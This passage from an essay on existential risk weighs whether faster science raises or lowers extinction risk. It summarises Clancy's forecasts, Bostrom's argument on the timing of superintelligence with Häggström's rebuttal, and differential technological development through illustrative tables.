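Clancy measures the future in units of one year of wellbeing for everyone alive today. In his preferred version of the model, a year of science is worth about 0.03 units, or roughly 240 million years of healthy life. The ranges in the table come from two versions of the model.

| Whose forecast | Chance of extinction in each year of danger | Faster science is bad if the future is worth more than |
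|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 19,000–91,000 years |
| Experts | 1 in 4,375 | 95–470 years |

Many people would value humanity's future at more than 470 years of the present, and some at far more than 91,000. Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, partly because the participants most worried about AI seem generally pessimistic. They also gave higher odds of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, than those least worried about AI (0.14 against 0.01 per cent by 2100).

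He gives the experts a 25 per cent chance of being right. If they are, he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the pace of science still affects when the danger starts, and a 50 per cent chance that science can't then shorten the dangerous period. Multiplying these gives about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction.

If the future is worth 10,000 years, even a 6 per cent chance gives an average loss of 0.06 × 10,000 ÷ 4,375, or about 0.14 years, which is nearly five times the benefit of a year of science. This calculation leaves out the chance that faster science reduces the risk. Clancy is reluctant to settle the question this way because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience. He recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals and funding both.

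Clancy's result is less reassuring about AI than about biology. He thinks the pace of science may no longer matter, because biologists may already have published what an attacker needs and only better AI is required to make it usable. In that case, faster progress in AI would bring the danger closer even though faster progress in biology would not. He also leaves out the risks of AI itself, partly because AI companies work outside the academic system he was studying.

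### The case for speed

About 60 million people die each year. If faster research eventually led to discoveries that prevented a tenth of those deaths, delaying them by a year would result in about six million more deaths, which later inventions could not reverse.

This matters most to people who hold a "person-affecting" view, the view that what matters is how things go for people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom noted in 2003 that they would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works out that balance, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

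In his simplest model, launching a superintelligence raises the life expectancy of people alive today even if there is a 97 per cent chance that it kills everyone. This assumes that people have 40 years left on average and would have more than about 1,300 if the launch succeeded. His other models include safety research, discounting and the diminishing value of extra years, but launching is often still worthwhile in them at high levels of risk. In many of them, the best option is to build the system quickly and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use.

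In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls it "abhorrent" to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances. A calculation limited to existing people ignores every later generation, and an average can look good even when almost everyone dies. In a reply under a forum version of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue that this person-affecting stance is correct, only that it might be part of a more plausible view.

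Faster research could also appeal to people who care about the distant future, if it brought protective technologies sooner. Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids near Earth, and a society with better rockets could deflect one. But Ord puts the natural risk of extinction below one in 1,000 per century, which leaves little natural risk to remove. Protection against dangers that people create would be more valuable. Scientists can start studying such a threat quickly once everyone can see it. About 5 per cent of new academic papers after May 2020 concerned covid, according to research that Clancy cites.

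Clancy also calculates how effective the protection would have to be. If the world has a 2 per cent chance of changing completely each year, the time of perils lasts 50 years on average. Starting it a year early makes it about 2 per cent longer, so a year of better science would have to cut the chance of extinction in each dangerous year by about 2 per cent to compensate. That is about eight times the 0.26 per cent by which he estimates a year of science reduces ordinary risks of death.

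The economic theorist Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that faster growth might also help by getting humanity through the dangerous period sooner, because rich societies spend more on safety. If the period carried a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year and lasted 50 years, the total risk would be about 5 per cent. Getting through it in 25 years would cut that risk by about half.

The experts' forecasts fit the idea that the danger is temporary. They imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing over 1 per cent of people will rise from 0.18 per cent before 2030 to 0.41 per cent by mid-century, then fall to 0.13 per cent. This is weak evidence because it comes from only 14 experts.

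Hurrying doesn't reduce a danger that comes from a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligence. If that step has a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster, taking it sooner leaves the chance at 5 per cent, or raises it if haste means less testing. Bostrom calls this a "step risk" and Ord a "transition risk", according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. More worryingly, people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks.

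### Speeding up some research and not all of it

Instead of speeding up all research, Bostrom proposes differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues emphasise which technology arrives first (*Differential technology development*, 2022). Governments already do something like this when they favour low-emission energy over fossil fuels.

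The table applies the idea to an invented case in which a dangerous biological tool is expected in 10 years and a defence against it in 14.

| | Tool arrives | Defence arrives | Years without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 |
| All research a year ahead | Year 9 | Year 13 | 4 |
| All research twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 |
| Tool research twice as fast, defence research 1.2 times as fast | Year 5 | Year 11.7 | 6.7 |
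| Only defence research twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 7 | 0 |

A lasting speed-up of all research halves the dangerous gap between a tool and the defence against it, as Aschenbrenner's argument requires, but a one-off gain of a year leaves the gap unchanged. If the tool is sped up more than the defence, the gap grows. That could easily happen with AI, because a vaccine has to go through slow clinical trials and an attack does not.

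Differential development requires people to foresee which technologies will be dangerous and influence when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and suggest the approach may be especially useful for synthetic biology and AI. In a 1955 article that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann was more doubtful, arguing that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together "to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought attempts to keep military science apart from open science worked for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that even a few years could be valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

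Ord points out that if speeding up everything is bad but speeding up some fields is good, then speeding up the remaining fields must be even worse than speeding up everything. This is uncomfortable for people who favour progress in general. The remaining fields could include much of science and technology, and the progress worth speeding up might be moral and political.

A general advance in AI doesn't automatically help defence more than attack, but people can choose where to use it. A government could pay scientists to use AI in research on vaccines and on detecting new viruses, and an AI company could refuse to help design dangerous viruses. Faster trials and spare vaccine factories would also shorten the wait for a defence.
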